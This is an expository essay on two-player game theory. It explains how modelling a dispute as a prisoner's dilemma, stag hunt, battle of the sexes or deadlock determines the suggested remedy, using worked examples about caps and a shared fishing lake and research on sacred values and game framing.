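# When a conflict of interest is modelled as a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

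## Four simple games and the remedy each one suggests

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. Economists, political scientists and philosophers often use very small games, with two parties and two choices each, to explain why people or governments fail to reach results they would all prefer.

The *players* are the parties who choose. An *option* is something a player can do, and an *outcome* is what happens once every player has picked an option. If two players have two options each, there are four possible outcomes. A *payoff* is a number that shows how a player ranks an outcome, based on everything that player cares about. A *payoff table* is a grid that gives each player's payoff for every outcome.

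In the simplest use of these tables, only the order of the numbers matters. A player prefers a 4 to a 3, but the numbers don't measure how strongly, or whether one player's 4 is worth more than another's. Payoffs don't have to be selfish either. If a player cares about a neighbour's welfare, or about justice, the payoff already includes that concern.

A *Nash equilibrium* is an outcome from which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. A *Pareto improvement* makes someone better off and no one worse off. In a *coordination failure*, the parties end up with an outcome that all of them rank below another available one, so they all have a reason to welcome a way out. But the Pareto test doesn't settle whether a change is good when it helps one player and hurts another, and much of politics consists of such changes.

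### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects whom a prosecutor tempts, separately, to inform on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a gentler story with the same structure. Bill has a blue cap but prefers red, and Rose has a red cap but prefers blue. Each would rather have two caps than one, and either cap than none. Each chooses whether to give their cap to the other ("cooperate") or keep it ("defect"). In each cell below, Bill's payoff comes first.

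| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Bill keeps** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Four letters label these payoffs. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects alone (4, both caps). R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate (3, the cap they wanted). P, the punishment, goes to each when both defect (2, the cap they started with). S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates alone (1, no cap). A game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S for both players.

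If Rose gives, Bill gets 4 by keeping and 3 by giving. If she keeps, he gets 2 by keeping and 1 by giving. Keeping is better for him either way, and the same holds for her, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to keep. Both giving would be a Pareto improvement, since each would get 3 instead of 2.

A friendly promise does not help, because Bill does better by keeping even if he is certain that Rose will give. The remedy is enforcement. If we treat the numbers as amounts, we can take two points from anyone who keeps. Keeping then yields 2 if the other player gives and 0 if the other keeps, while giving still yields 3 or 1, so both players give. Both would vote for this penalty in advance, since it raises each player's payoff from 2 to 3 and neither ever incurs it. The philosopher Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the social contract*, calls this kind of game, in which cooperation is best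 for each player whatever the other does, the Prisoner's Delight.

### The stag hunt

Now suppose Bill and Rose would each be ashamed to walk off with both caps, and would prefer a fair swap. The fair swap now gets a 4, and walking off with both caps gets a 3.

| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The order is R > T > P > S, which is also how the political scientist Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, ranks the payoffs of a stag hunt. Rousseau supplied the story: hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, and any of them may run off after a passing hare. (Some versions set T equal to P, because a hare is worth the same whatever the others do.)

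The game has two equilibria, one where both give and one where both keep, because Rose and Bill each do best by matching the other's choice. Neither gains by cheating a partner who cooperates, but each risks being the only one to cooperate. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, values a share of the deer at 4, a hare at 3 and waiting for the deer alone at 0. With these values, a hunter should go for the deer only if the chance that the other will join in is above three in four. A hunter who thinks the chance is even will sensibly take the hare, even though both would prefer to share the deer.

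So the players need assurance. The term comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who in 1967 contrasted an "assurance problem" with an "isolation paradox", his name for a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Hammond (2008) explains in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* that cooperating is a player's best reply in the assurance problem if everyone else cooperates, but is never the best reply in the isolation paradox. A public pledge or a visible first step may be enough to assure the players. Talk alone is not always enough. In the table above, even if Bill secretly plans to keep, he gets 3 instead of 2 when Rose gives, so he has a motive to promise to give whatever he plans to do.

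Skyrms also shows that an apparent prisoner's dilemma can turn out to be a stag hunt once the players expect to meet again. Suppose that each round of the game in the first cap table has a 60 percent chance of being followed by another, which makes 2.5 rounds on average. Players either always defect or follow a "trigger" rule, which is to cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. Two trigger players earn 3 a round, or 7.5 in all. Two constant defectors earn 2 a round, or 5 in all. When a defector meets a trigger player, they get 4 and 1 in the first round and 2 each in every later one, for totals of 7 and 4. The order is now 7.5 > 7 > 5 > 4, which makes the game a stag hunt. (If the chance of another round is below one half, defecting against a trigger player still earns more than cooperating.) As Skyrms points out, repetition does not secure cooperation, but each player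 now does better by cooperating if the other follows the trigger rule.

### The battle of the sexes

Next, Bill and Rose order caps for a two-person team, each without seeing the other's order. Both want the caps to match, but Bill prefers red and Rose prefers blue.

| | Rose orders red | Rose orders blue |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill orders red** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Bill orders blue** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

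The traditional name comes from a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. T, R, P and S do not fit this table, because neither colour is "cooperation". Rose and Bill have a coordination problem, since both matching outcomes are equilibria and either is a Pareto improvement on a mismatch. But moving from matching on red to matching on blue helps Rose and leaves Bill worse off, so neither matching outcome is a Pareto improvement on the other. Both lie on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible, and Rose and Bill disagree about which one to choose.

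Enforcement would add nothing, since nobody wants to break an agreement once it exists, and assurance that the other wants to match doesn't settle which colour to use. The remaining remedy is bargaining. They might toss a coin, alternate from season to season, or let one choose the colour and the other the badge. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, defines a bargaining problem as one in which several self-enforcing agreements exist that all parties prefer to no agreement, but the parties rank those agreements differently. He regards the battle of the sexes as a minimal model of it. Real bargaining takes time and involves offers, holding out and bluffs about the least one would accept. A four-cell grid can't represent any of this.

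### Deadlock

This game is the same as the original choice between giving and keeping, except that Bill now prefers his own blue cap to Rose's red one, and Rose prefers her red cap to his blue one. Each would still be happiest with both caps.

| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Bill keeps** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

The payoffs are ordered T > P > R > S. Both players keep, and no other outcome would be better for both. A penalty heavy enough to make them both give would leave each with 2 instead of 3. Repeating the game doesn't make mutual giving better either, since over 2.5 rounds it earns each player 5, while mutual keeping earns each 7.5.

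One player with this ranking is enough to remove the shared gain. If Bill wants the swap and Rose does not, forcing it benefits him at her expense. In Oye's trade example, a government believes in national self-sufficiency and so prefers mutual protection to mutual openness. He thinks it makes no sense to speak of "cooperation" between that government and a convinced free trader, and he applies the same reasoning to arms races. Bill could offer Rose money along with his cap, but that adds an outcome that was not in the table. If some price suits both of them, they are back to bargaining.

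Oye advises anyone observing a conflict to consider deadlock before puzzling over why the parties failed to realize a mutual interest. The advice comes from *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, in which Wagner, another political scientist, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the international conflicts that scholars had used them to explain.

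### How the table settles the remedy

Bill and Rose both keep their caps in the prisoner's dilemma and in deadlock. An onlooker who sees only that can't tell whether to recommend a penalty for keeping or to leave them alone. The penalty makes sense if each of them prefers the swap to keeping what they have, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but not if they prefer the reverse, as in deadlock. Whoever fills in the payoff table therefore largely chooses the remedy, often before any visible analysis begins.

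Researchers who use these games know how important this step is. Bruns (2018) describes how changes in the ranking of outcomes turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a stag hunt into a game with no conflict. In *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, Martin infers the type of institution from the type of problem. She argues that multilateral arrangements may be an efficient answer to coordination problems but not to "collaboration" problems, her field's usual name for situations like the prisoner's dilemma. Fearon writes that most of the "action" is in the arguments over what the right preferences are and what "cooperate" and "defect" mean in a given case.

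A modeler must choose at least four inputs: the players, the options, the payoffs and the *baseline*, which is the outcome against which the model counts gains and losses. Holzinger's *Common Goods, Matrix Games and Institutional Response* gives an example that shows how much changing one input can alter the model. Two states share the same air, and each sets a strict or a lax emission standard. A strict standard contributes two units of clean air and a lax one contributes one. To add numbers to her example, suppose each unit costs the state that provides it 3 and gives both states a benefit of 2. Two strict states then get 2 each, and two lax states get 1 each. If only one state is strict, it gets 0 and the lax state gets 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the remedy it suggests is an enforceable treaty.

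Now let one state, the greener one, value each unit at 4 and leave everything else alone. The green state's payoff comes first.

| | Neighbour strict | Neighbour lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Green state strict** | 10, 2 | 6, 3 |
| **Green state lax** | 9, 0 | 5, 1 |

The green state does best with a strict standard whatever its neighbour does, and the neighbour does best with a lax one. Without a treaty, the green state gets 6 and its neighbour gets 3. A treaty that made both strict would raise the green state to 10 and lower its neighbour to 2. Holzinger concludes that distribution is the only problem left in such a game. Comparing the treaty with the outcome in which both are lax (5 and 1) can hide this problem, because both states then appear to gain. But they would not be at that outcome without a treaty.

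Which game people are in depends on physical facts as well as preferences. Skyrms imagines two men in a rowboat. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles, and they are in a stag hunt. In a second version, each man has a full set of oars and both are tired. Both would like to be across the lake, but each prefers not to row whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who understood what the men want but was wrong about the oars would prescribe the wrong remedy.

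### Misframing and the opposite mistake

A *distributive conflict* is a dispute over how to divide a gain or a burden, like the one between the two states with different tastes for clean air. A *value disagreement* is a dispute in which the parties rank the outcomes differently because they differ about what is good or right. If Rose's cap belonged to her late father and she thinks it wrong to trade such things, while Bill sees it as an ordinary cap, they have a value disagreement, and it would remain one even if trust or policing improved. *Misframing* is modelling a distributive conflict or a value disagreement as a coordination failure.

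Many disputes combine a need to coordinate with a conflict of interest. Bill and Rose do need to coordinate on a team colour, and a modeler can correctly say so. The mistake is to treat the choice of red over blue as part of the solution that everyone should welcome. Holzinger's *The problems of collective action* lists defection and coordination as only two of five types of problem that groups face, alongside distribution, disagreement and instability.

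A mediator who makes the reverse error and mistakes a stag hunt for deadlock will send both parties home with 2 when each could have had 4. The mistake can also confirm itself. If Bill wrongly believes that Rose would never give up her cap, he keeps his, and Rose then concludes that he would never give up his. If the first cap table is the right one, mistaking the game for deadlock means that nobody sets up the penalty both players would have voted for.

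## Filling the table with payoffs the parties do not have

A modeler who identifies the right players and options can still misframe a dispute by entering numbers that do not describe what the players want. This mistake is easy to make when outcomes are measured in a natural unit, such as tonnes, dollars or lives.

### Two towns and a lake

Two towns, Upper and Lower, share a lake. Each fishes either lightly or heavily. If both fish heavily, they run down the stock, and each catches less than if both fished lightly. The table gives each town's yearly catch in tonnes, with Upper's first.

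| | Lower fishes lightly | Lower fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **Upper fishes lightly** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Upper fishes heavily** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

These are the numbers from the first cap table, so if each town wants as much fish as possible, the towns are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both fish heavily and land 2 tonnes each, whereas a quota limiting both to light fishing would give them 3 tonnes each. The diagnosis is familiar. *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, a chapter in an open textbook, says a prisoner's dilemma underlies the management of fisheries, rangelands, watersheds and the global climate.

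Now suppose that people in Lower object to limits on their fishing as such. They like fish, but they would rather land 2 tonnes without limits than 3 tonnes under them. Lower then ranks heavy/heavy above light/light. With Upper's choice listed first, Lower's payoffs become 2 for light/light, 4 for light/heavy, 1 for heavy/light and 3 for heavy/heavy. Upper still cares only about fish, so we can still use its catches as its payoffs.

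| | Lower fishes lightly | Lower fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **Upper fishes lightly** | 3, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Upper fishes heavily** | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |

This game is a one-sided deadlock. Each town still does better by fishing heavily whatever the other does, so the harbour records look the same as before, but the payoffs in every cell now sum to 5. Because the payoffs only record an order, the sum shows only that the two rankings are exact opposites. That is the most conflict two rankings can have, so none of the four outcomes is a Pareto improvement on another. The quota moves the towns from 2, 3 to 3, 2, which favours only Upper.

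Suppose Lower objects to fishing lightly as much as it would to losing *c* tonnes of fish. Light/light is then worth 3 − *c* to Lower, and heavy/heavy is worth 2. If *c* is below 1, the towns are still in a prisoner's dilemma and the quota helps both, but if *c* is above 1, the quota harms Lower. A modeler can't work out which is the case from the catches alone.

Real side payments could change this. Upper gains one tonne from the quota, so it would give up anything less than a tonne to get it. Lower needs more than *c* − 1 tonnes to accept. If *c* is 1.5, any transfer between half a tonne and one tonne leaves both towns better off than heavy/heavy. If *c* is above 2, no transfer works, because Lower's objection outweighs the two extra tonnes the quota produces in all. The fact that Upper *could* compensate Lower shows only that the towns have something to bargain over. Unless Upper actually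 makes the transfer, the quota leaves Lower worse off.

### What a payoff should contain

Game theory does not require the modeler to enter payoffs in tonnes. Payoffs cover everything a player cares about, and the philosopher Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, accordingly calls the preferences behind them "total subjective comparative evaluations". If Lower dislikes limits, that dislike should be counted in the payoff, not treated as a further reason that Lower weighs against it.

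The economist Ken Binmore has also argued for all-inclusive payoffs. In *Why all the fuss* (2015), he calls the analysis of the prisoner's dilemma trivial. On this reading it is, because a player who, all things considered, prefers to defect whatever the other does has no remaining reason to cooperate.

The claim that a quota helps both towns follows if the payoffs represent their total preferences. The mistake is to prove it for those payoffs and then apply it to tonnes. If someone objects that Lower hates limits, the modeler may reply that payoffs include everything by definition. Payoffs in the theory do, but the numbers in the first lake table measure only tonnes. An analyst makes a similar mistake by assuming that two rival states rank the outcomes the same way because their weapons cost the same.

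Hausman also argues that if preferences are defined by what a person chooses, as some economists define them, they cannot include everything in a prisoner's dilemma table. In the table, player 1 prefers the outcomes in which player 2 cooperates, but player 1 never gets to choose whether player 2 cooperates. Similarly, neither town on the lake can move from light/light to heavy/heavy, or back, by itself. By fishing heavily, Lower may reveal that it prefers light/heavy to light/light, and heavy/heavy to heavy/light. Its choice doesn't reveal how it ranks heavy/heavy against light/light, the comparison that determines whether the quota helps.

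A little counting shows how much this leaves open. Ties aside, a town can rank four outcomes in 24 ways. In six of these it does better by fishing heavily whatever the other town does, and only one of the six puts light/light above heavy/heavy. So two towns that both have this reason to fish heavily could be in any of 36 games, of which exactly one is a prisoner's dilemma. (This doesn't make the odds one in 36. Most people like fish, and some of the rankings would be very strange.)

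Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, argues that Hausman's account of preference doesn't capture what economists mean, and that economics can do without an explicit definition. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends the account against Angner and other critics. The lake example holds whoever is right, because a tonne of fish is not a preference on either view.

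In *Testing game theory*, Weibull (2000) distinguishes a *game protocol* from a *game*. A game protocol consists of the moves open to the players and the material consequences of each way that play can go. A game is a protocol together with the players' preferences. His example is a small version of the ultimatum experiment, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and another responds. The proposer can offer either half or a tenth. The responder must accept an offer of half but can reject an offer of a tenth, leaving both with nothing.

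Early experimenters with the ultimatum game assumed that subjects wanted only money, and so predicted that proposers would offer the smallest share and responders would accept it. Many proposers offered much more, and many responders rejected small shares. Some researchers concluded that game theory had failed. Weibull replies that they had tested several assumptions together, including the one about money. If a responder would rather both get nothing than accept a tenth, and the proposer knows this and prefers an even split to nothing, then game theory predicts the even split.

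Weibull also points out that people may care about how an outcome was reached. Falk and colleagues had found that responders' willingness to reject a low offer depends on what else the proposer could have offered. A 90/10 split looks mean if the proposer could have offered 50/50, but less so if the only alternative was 100/0. For the lake, this means that the light/light cell may cover two different outcomes, one where the towns choose to fish lightly and one where they do so because inspectors are watching. The catch is 3 tonnes each either way, but people who object to limits as such could be content with the first and resent the second.

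The psychologist Colman (2003), by contrast, concludes that orthodox conceptions of rationality are deficient, because players in the laboratory cooperate more, and earn more, than strict rationality would permit. This conclusion doesn't follow until someone has checked how the subjects ranked the outcomes. In *'Testing' game theory* (2005), Hausman suggests that experimenters can instead use game theory to learn which game their subjects are playing.

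*The Continued Misuse of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a teacher who ran a prisoner's dilemma in class. Seven students booed an eighth, whom the teacher then praised as the only one who had understood the game. But the booing was part of what the eighth student received, and the stated payoffs did not include it.

The social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut made the same distinction in *Interpersonal Relations* (1978), between *given* and *effective* payoffs. The given payoffs are what each person gets directly from the situation. The effective payoffs, which guide behaviour, are the given payoffs adjusted for the other person's results, the future and any principles at stake. The next table converts Lower's catches into effective payoffs in four ways. In all four, Upper cares only about its own catch.

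| What Lower cares about | Light/light | Light/heavy | Heavy/light | Heavy/heavy | What the quota does for Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own catch | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Helps |
| Both towns' total catch | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | Helps |
| Its own catch minus Upper's | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | Makes no difference |
| Its own catch, minus 1.5 for fishing lightly | 1.5 | 4 | −0.5 | 2 | Harms |

In the second row, Lower cares about the total catch, so it fishes lightly even without a quota, while Upper fishes heavily and lands 4 tonnes. The quota would then reduce Upper's catch by a tonne. So generosity on one side can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a conflict of interest.

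The dilemma can remain even when the payoffs are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that players who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, can all do worse than if they had not. If Upper wants fish for its hospital and Lower wants fish for its school, and neither cares about the other's cause, the first lake table may be right.

Modelers can also go wrong by using one set of payoffs to represent several different things. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) complained that economists give a person a single preference ordering and expect it to show his interests, his welfare, what he thinks ought to be done and what he will choose. He wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Sen contrasted *sympathy*, in which another person's welfare affects your own, with *commitment*, in which you act on a principle even when doing so lowers your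 welfare. He thought that commitment called for a richer structure than one ranking, including "metarankings", which are rankings of preference rankings.

Lower might object because limits make its people miserable, or on principle, because they think nobody has the right to impose a quota even though they agree they would eat better under one. In both cases, a total ranking in Hausman's sense puts heavy/heavy above light/light, so it no longer measures welfare. An adviser might still believe that the quota would be good for Lower. That would be an argument for overruling Lower about its own affairs, and the adviser should defend it as one, but it doesn't show that the towns have failed to coordinate.

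Putting everything into the payoffs makes a model harder to test. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, considers it false that people maximise *manifest* payoffs, such as money. He considers the claim that they maximise utility unfalsifiable, since nobody can observe utility and a theorist can adapt it to fit any behaviour. A critic of the quota explains very little if their only evidence that Lower loves freedom is that Lower votes against quotas.

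So the rankings need evidence of their own. Weibull suggests asking subjects to rank the possible plays, making the rankings public, asking whether anyone wants to change theirs, and repeating this until the rankings stop changing. He warns that people who expect to play the game afterwards may have a reason to misreport. Lower certainly would, since a town that hopes for a side payment benefits from exaggerating how much it dislikes limits.

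### Money and sacred values

The side payment in the lake example rested on the assumption that adding something valuable to a deal makes it more attractive. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* by surveying 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

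All the participants opposed the compromises. Some also held the issue as a *sacred value*, meaning that they ruled out trading it for peace no matter how great the benefit to their people. Ginges and colleagues call these participants moral absolutists. They made up 46 percent of the settlers on giving up part of the "Land of Israel", 54 percent of the students on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and about 80 percent of the refugees on the right of return.

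The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. One contained only the compromise, one added a material benefit, and one added a symbolic concession by the other side. They ran two experiments with each group, and the table shows one experiment per group.

| Group | Compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99 percent of Judea and Samaria (the West Bank) | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claims to a right of return |
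| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

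Participants who were not absolutists reacted as a bargaining model would predict. When the deal came with an added benefit, they felt less outrage and showed less support for violent opposition to the deal. The added benefit made absolutists angrier and raised their support for violence. Ginges and colleagues found this pattern in all three groups. The benefit was cash in some experiments, but in the other experiments with settlers and refugees it was a life of peace and prosperity, free from the threat of violence.

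The symbolic concessions softened the absolutists' opposition. They roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among the students and the odds that refugees would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. Among settlers, intense support for a violent response fell to about a quarter of its previous level. The concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would succeed, so the effect probably didn't come from a belief that peace had become more likely.

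A payoff table can represent all of this if the modeler ranks "giving up the land for money" below "giving up the land", as the absolutists seem to. But a modeler who uses money as the payoff will record an improvement in the cell that has become worse. If people in Lower regard their fishing rights this way, Upper's offer of fish could make reluctant neighbours furious, while an apology for some old wrong might work better.

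The deals in the experiment were hypothetical, and survey answers about outrage and violence can differ from what people do when offered a real treaty. The researchers assigned the deals at random, but they couldn't assign people to be absolutists, who may differ from the others in many ways. The result also doesn't justify treating every strong preference as sacred. More than half of the settlers were not absolutists, and the ordinary logic of side payments held for them.

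*What Sustains Wars*, a later paper, repeats the warning that material incentives could backfire with the most committed fighters, but acknowledges that people in such conflicts may also do a good deal of cost-benefit calculation. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts*, a 2021 study of Israelis, partly supports the idea that information about losses can shift attitudes, finding that a concrete future threat to democracy could shift them among non-religious Israelis. Costs still matter to many people in a conflict over values, but the modeler has to find out which costs matter to whom.

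### Can a new description change the game?

Defenders of the coordination reading can use this evidence too. If people's preferences depend on whether an offer looks like a bribe or an apology, they may also depend on whether a dispute looks like a contest or a joint project. Presenting the lake as a shared problem might then help make it one by changing what the parties want.

The best-known evidence for this comes from *The name of the game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004), in which Stanford undergraduates and Israeli pilots played a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. The rules and stakes were the same for everyone, but half the players heard it called the "Community Game" and the other half the "Wall Street Game" (in Hebrew for the pilots). About two thirds of the Stanford students cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, against about one third in the Wall Street Game.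 People who had predicted the players' behaviour from their reputations greatly underestimated the effect of the name, and the reputations did not distinguish cooperators from defectors.

Players can also name the game themselves. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran a contribution game among the Orma of Kenya, the players likened it to *harambee*, a local custom of collecting money for shared projects. She thinks this partly explains why they gave so much.

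Weibull's theory allows for such effects. He imagines two people who each prefer a fair split if the other would also choose one, and a greedy split if the other is greedy. The same rules and money can then produce two different games, one between generous players and one between selfish players. A name could influence which of the two such a pair plays.

*Social Framing Effects* (2012), by Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, tested whether a game's name changes what players want or only what they expect of each other. Players again cooperated more in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game". The difference disappeared when only one of the two players controlled their own action, and also when the players moved in turn. If the word "community" had made people want to cooperate, it should have had the same effect in those versions. The paper concludes that the names affect people's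 beliefs more than their preferences, and that they serve as a coordination device.

Because of this, part of the defenders' reply still holds. Suppose that both towns rank light/light first, as in a stag hunt, and fish heavily only because each expects the other to. A name that leads each to expect restraint then provides assurance with little effort. Calling the same lake a battleground could do real damage by giving each town a reason to expect the other to fish heavily.

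Renaming the quota the "Community Lake Plan" wouldn't make it work in the second lake table, because people in Lower would still face the limits they objected to. Lower would rather fish heavily even if it were certain that Upper would fish lightly, and it also prefers heavy/heavy to light/light, so its problem is not a lack of trust. In the naming experiments, mutual cooperation paid both subjects more than mutual defection, and there's no sign that they objected to cooperating as such. The experiments therefore show that a name can bring people to a result that most of them probably liked already, but not that it can make them like a result they had ranked below the status quo.

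People do change their minds about such things, sometimes for good reasons. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Scott Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod draw on historical cases, surveys and interviews with leaders to suggest ways of overcoming the barriers sacred values create. If someone persuades Lower that limits are acceptable, the first lake table becomes accurate and the quota helps both towns. But a modeler can't enter the preferences Lower would have after being persuaded and then claim that Lower already has reason to welcome the quota. Upper might instead be persuaded to share Lower's view of limits, in which case both towns would be content to keep fishing heavily and neither would need a quota.

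## Reducing many possible agreements to one act called "cooperate"

A modeler can enter the right payoffs and still misframe a dispute by leaving out options. This happens when the players could cooperate in several ways and disagree about which to choose, but the payoff table has a single option called "cooperate".

### Two ways to share the lake

Suppose both towns on the lake want only fish, and nobody minds limits. The stock has fallen, so without an agreement each town lands 1 tonne a year. With an agreement they could land 6 tonnes between them. Upper owns two thirds of the boats, and Lower has two thirds of the people. Agreement A divides the catch by boats, giving Upper 4 tonnes and Lower 2. Agreement B divides it by population, giving Upper 2 tonnes and Lower 4.

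A modeler who wants one "cooperate" option can average the two agreements, which gives each town 3 tonnes. To complete the table, suppose a town that breaks the limits alone lands 5 tonnes and the other lands none.

| | Lower cooperates | Lower defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Upper cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Upper defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it suggests hiring an inspector. But an inspector would first need to know how much each town may catch, which is exactly what the towns disagree about. Here is the choice they face before any inspector can start work:

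| | Lower accepts only A | Lower accepts only B |
|---|---|---|
| **Upper accepts only A** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Upper accepts only B** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

This is a battle of the sexes. Either agreement would leave both towns better off than having no agreement, so both mayors can truthfully say that cooperation would benefit everyone, though Upper's mayor means A and Lower's mayor means B. Both agreements are also on the Pareto frontier, where one town can gain only if the other loses.

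Averaging makes no sense if the payoffs only record an order. Writing 10 instead of 4 for agreement A would leave Upper's ranking unchanged but raise its average from 3 to 6. Here the payoffs are tonnes, so the average describes an equal split, or the expected result of a coin toss between A and B. The towns may well settle on one of these, but Upper would give up a tonne compared with A, and Lower a tonne compared with B. The equal split is therefore a third agreement that they would have to negotiate, and a modeler who starts from it assumes that the negotiation is already over.

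Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, argues that treating cooperation as a yes-or-no matter draws attention away from distribution and from joint gains the parties miss. He imagines two parties who disagree about whether to adopt agreement A or agreement B. Both prefer either one to a poorer agreement C, and prefer C to no agreement. One party commits itself to C unless the other accepts A. On the lake, C might be a quota so strict that each town lands only 1.5 tonnes. If Upper can bind itself to C, Lower must choose between 1.5 tonnes under C and 2 tonnes under A, so it accepts A. Upper gets its way with a threat, yet both options it offered would count as "cooperate".

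### Krasner's disputes on the Pareto frontier

Many political scientists explained international institutions as remedies for market failure, meaning that states were stuck at an outcome they could all improve on. In *Global Communications and National Power: Life on the Pareto Frontier* (1991), Stephen Krasner argued that in global communications, states had instead disagreed about which point on the Pareto frontier to choose.

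Two of Krasner's cases were broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the Earth from space). In both, governments disagreed about whether a state needs another's consent to transmit programmes to its people or collect satellite data about its territory. Issues in Science and Technology's *Commercial Satellite Imagery Comes of Age* describes how the Soviet bloc and developing countries lobbied for years for a right to review, and possibly withhold, satellite data about their territories. The principles that the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1986 did not mention such a right. On broadcasting, Sundahl later argued in *Information Warfare* that satellite broadcasts require the receiving state's consent even in wartime. Krasner argues that no common regime developed because power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles, so the stronger states did as they pleased.

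The radio spectrum was different because every state needed some rules to stop transmitters on the same frequency from interfering with each other. Until the 1970s, Krasner writes, states mainly wanted to avoid outcomes that were bad for all of them, and there was little conflict. Later they fought over who would get what. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1982) reported contention at a 1979 world radio conference over both the spectrum and the geostationary orbit, in which a satellite stays above one spot on the equator. According to Ronalds, in *Plugging-in the Third World*, it was the first general conference of its kind at which developing countries would hold a majority of the votes.

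Krasner's remaining case was telecommunications, including satellites. The members of INTELSAT, an international satellite organization, had given it the exclusive right to run the global commercial system. Snow reports that this ban on rivals was easily the most controversial issue when the members renegotiated the agreements. By then Canada had its own system, Indonesia was designing one, and European and Arab states were considering others. Krasner dates the serious distributional conflict in telecommunications to the 1980s, but according to Snow, the members were already arguing about competing satellites around 1970.

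Krasner concludes that the states' relative power mainly determined which point they reached. New technologies shifted that power and so reopened old settlements. He accepts that institutions were necessary, since everyone would have been worse off without them, but he thinks power explains their terms better than market failure does. He says models of market failure tend to leave power out because, if a change would help one party and harm nobody, someone clever might find it without threatening or coercing anyone.

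Sebenius agrees that the telecommunications disputes were about distribution, but he finds it a very strong claim that the results lay on the frontier. Krasner would need to show that no other arrangement would have been better for everyone, which is hard to believe given the strife and inefficiency in these areas. States can fight over shares and also waste some of what they are fighting over. Sebenius also cites the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that talk of "bargaining power" can amount to saying that negotiations are won by those who win them. To avoid this circular reasoning, an analyst has to measure power separately from the result, for instance by asking who would lose less if the talks failed.

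### Bargaining first, enforcement afterwards

Krasner argues that coordination problems in which states disagree over terms are more common in international politics than problems of cheating. Fearon replies that states usually face both, because they must first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then enforce it. He considers a repeated prisoner's dilemma a reasonable model of enforcing a given agreement, but a poor model of the bargaining that precedes it.

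The two stages affect each other. Suppose that the towns have signed an agreement and that the first violation ends it for good. A town that cheats catches 5 tonnes in the year before the other notices, and 1 tonne a year after that. If the agreement gives each town 3 tonnes a year, honouring it is at least as good as cheating for a town that values next year's fish at least half as much as this year's. A town that gets only 2 tonnes has less to lose if the agreement ends, so it must value next year's fish at least three quarters as much. Similarly, in Fearon's model, states that care more about the future can enforce more agreements, and between equally powerful states, lopsided agreements are harder to enforce than even ones.

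But caring about the future can also make it harder to reach an agreement. Fearon's model has only two possible deals, and each side holds out for the one it prefers until somebody gives in. Upper loses 1 tonne for each year without an agreement, because it lands 1 tonne instead of the 2 it could have had by accepting B. If Lower gives in first, Upper gains 2 extra tonnes in every later year. If Upper discounts the future at 10 percent a year, those extra tonnes are worth 20 tonnes today, so waiting another year is worthwhile if there is a one-in-twenty chance that Lower will give in that year. If Upper cares more about the future and discounts it at 5 percent, the extra tonnes are worth 40 tonnes today, and a one-in-forty chance is enough.

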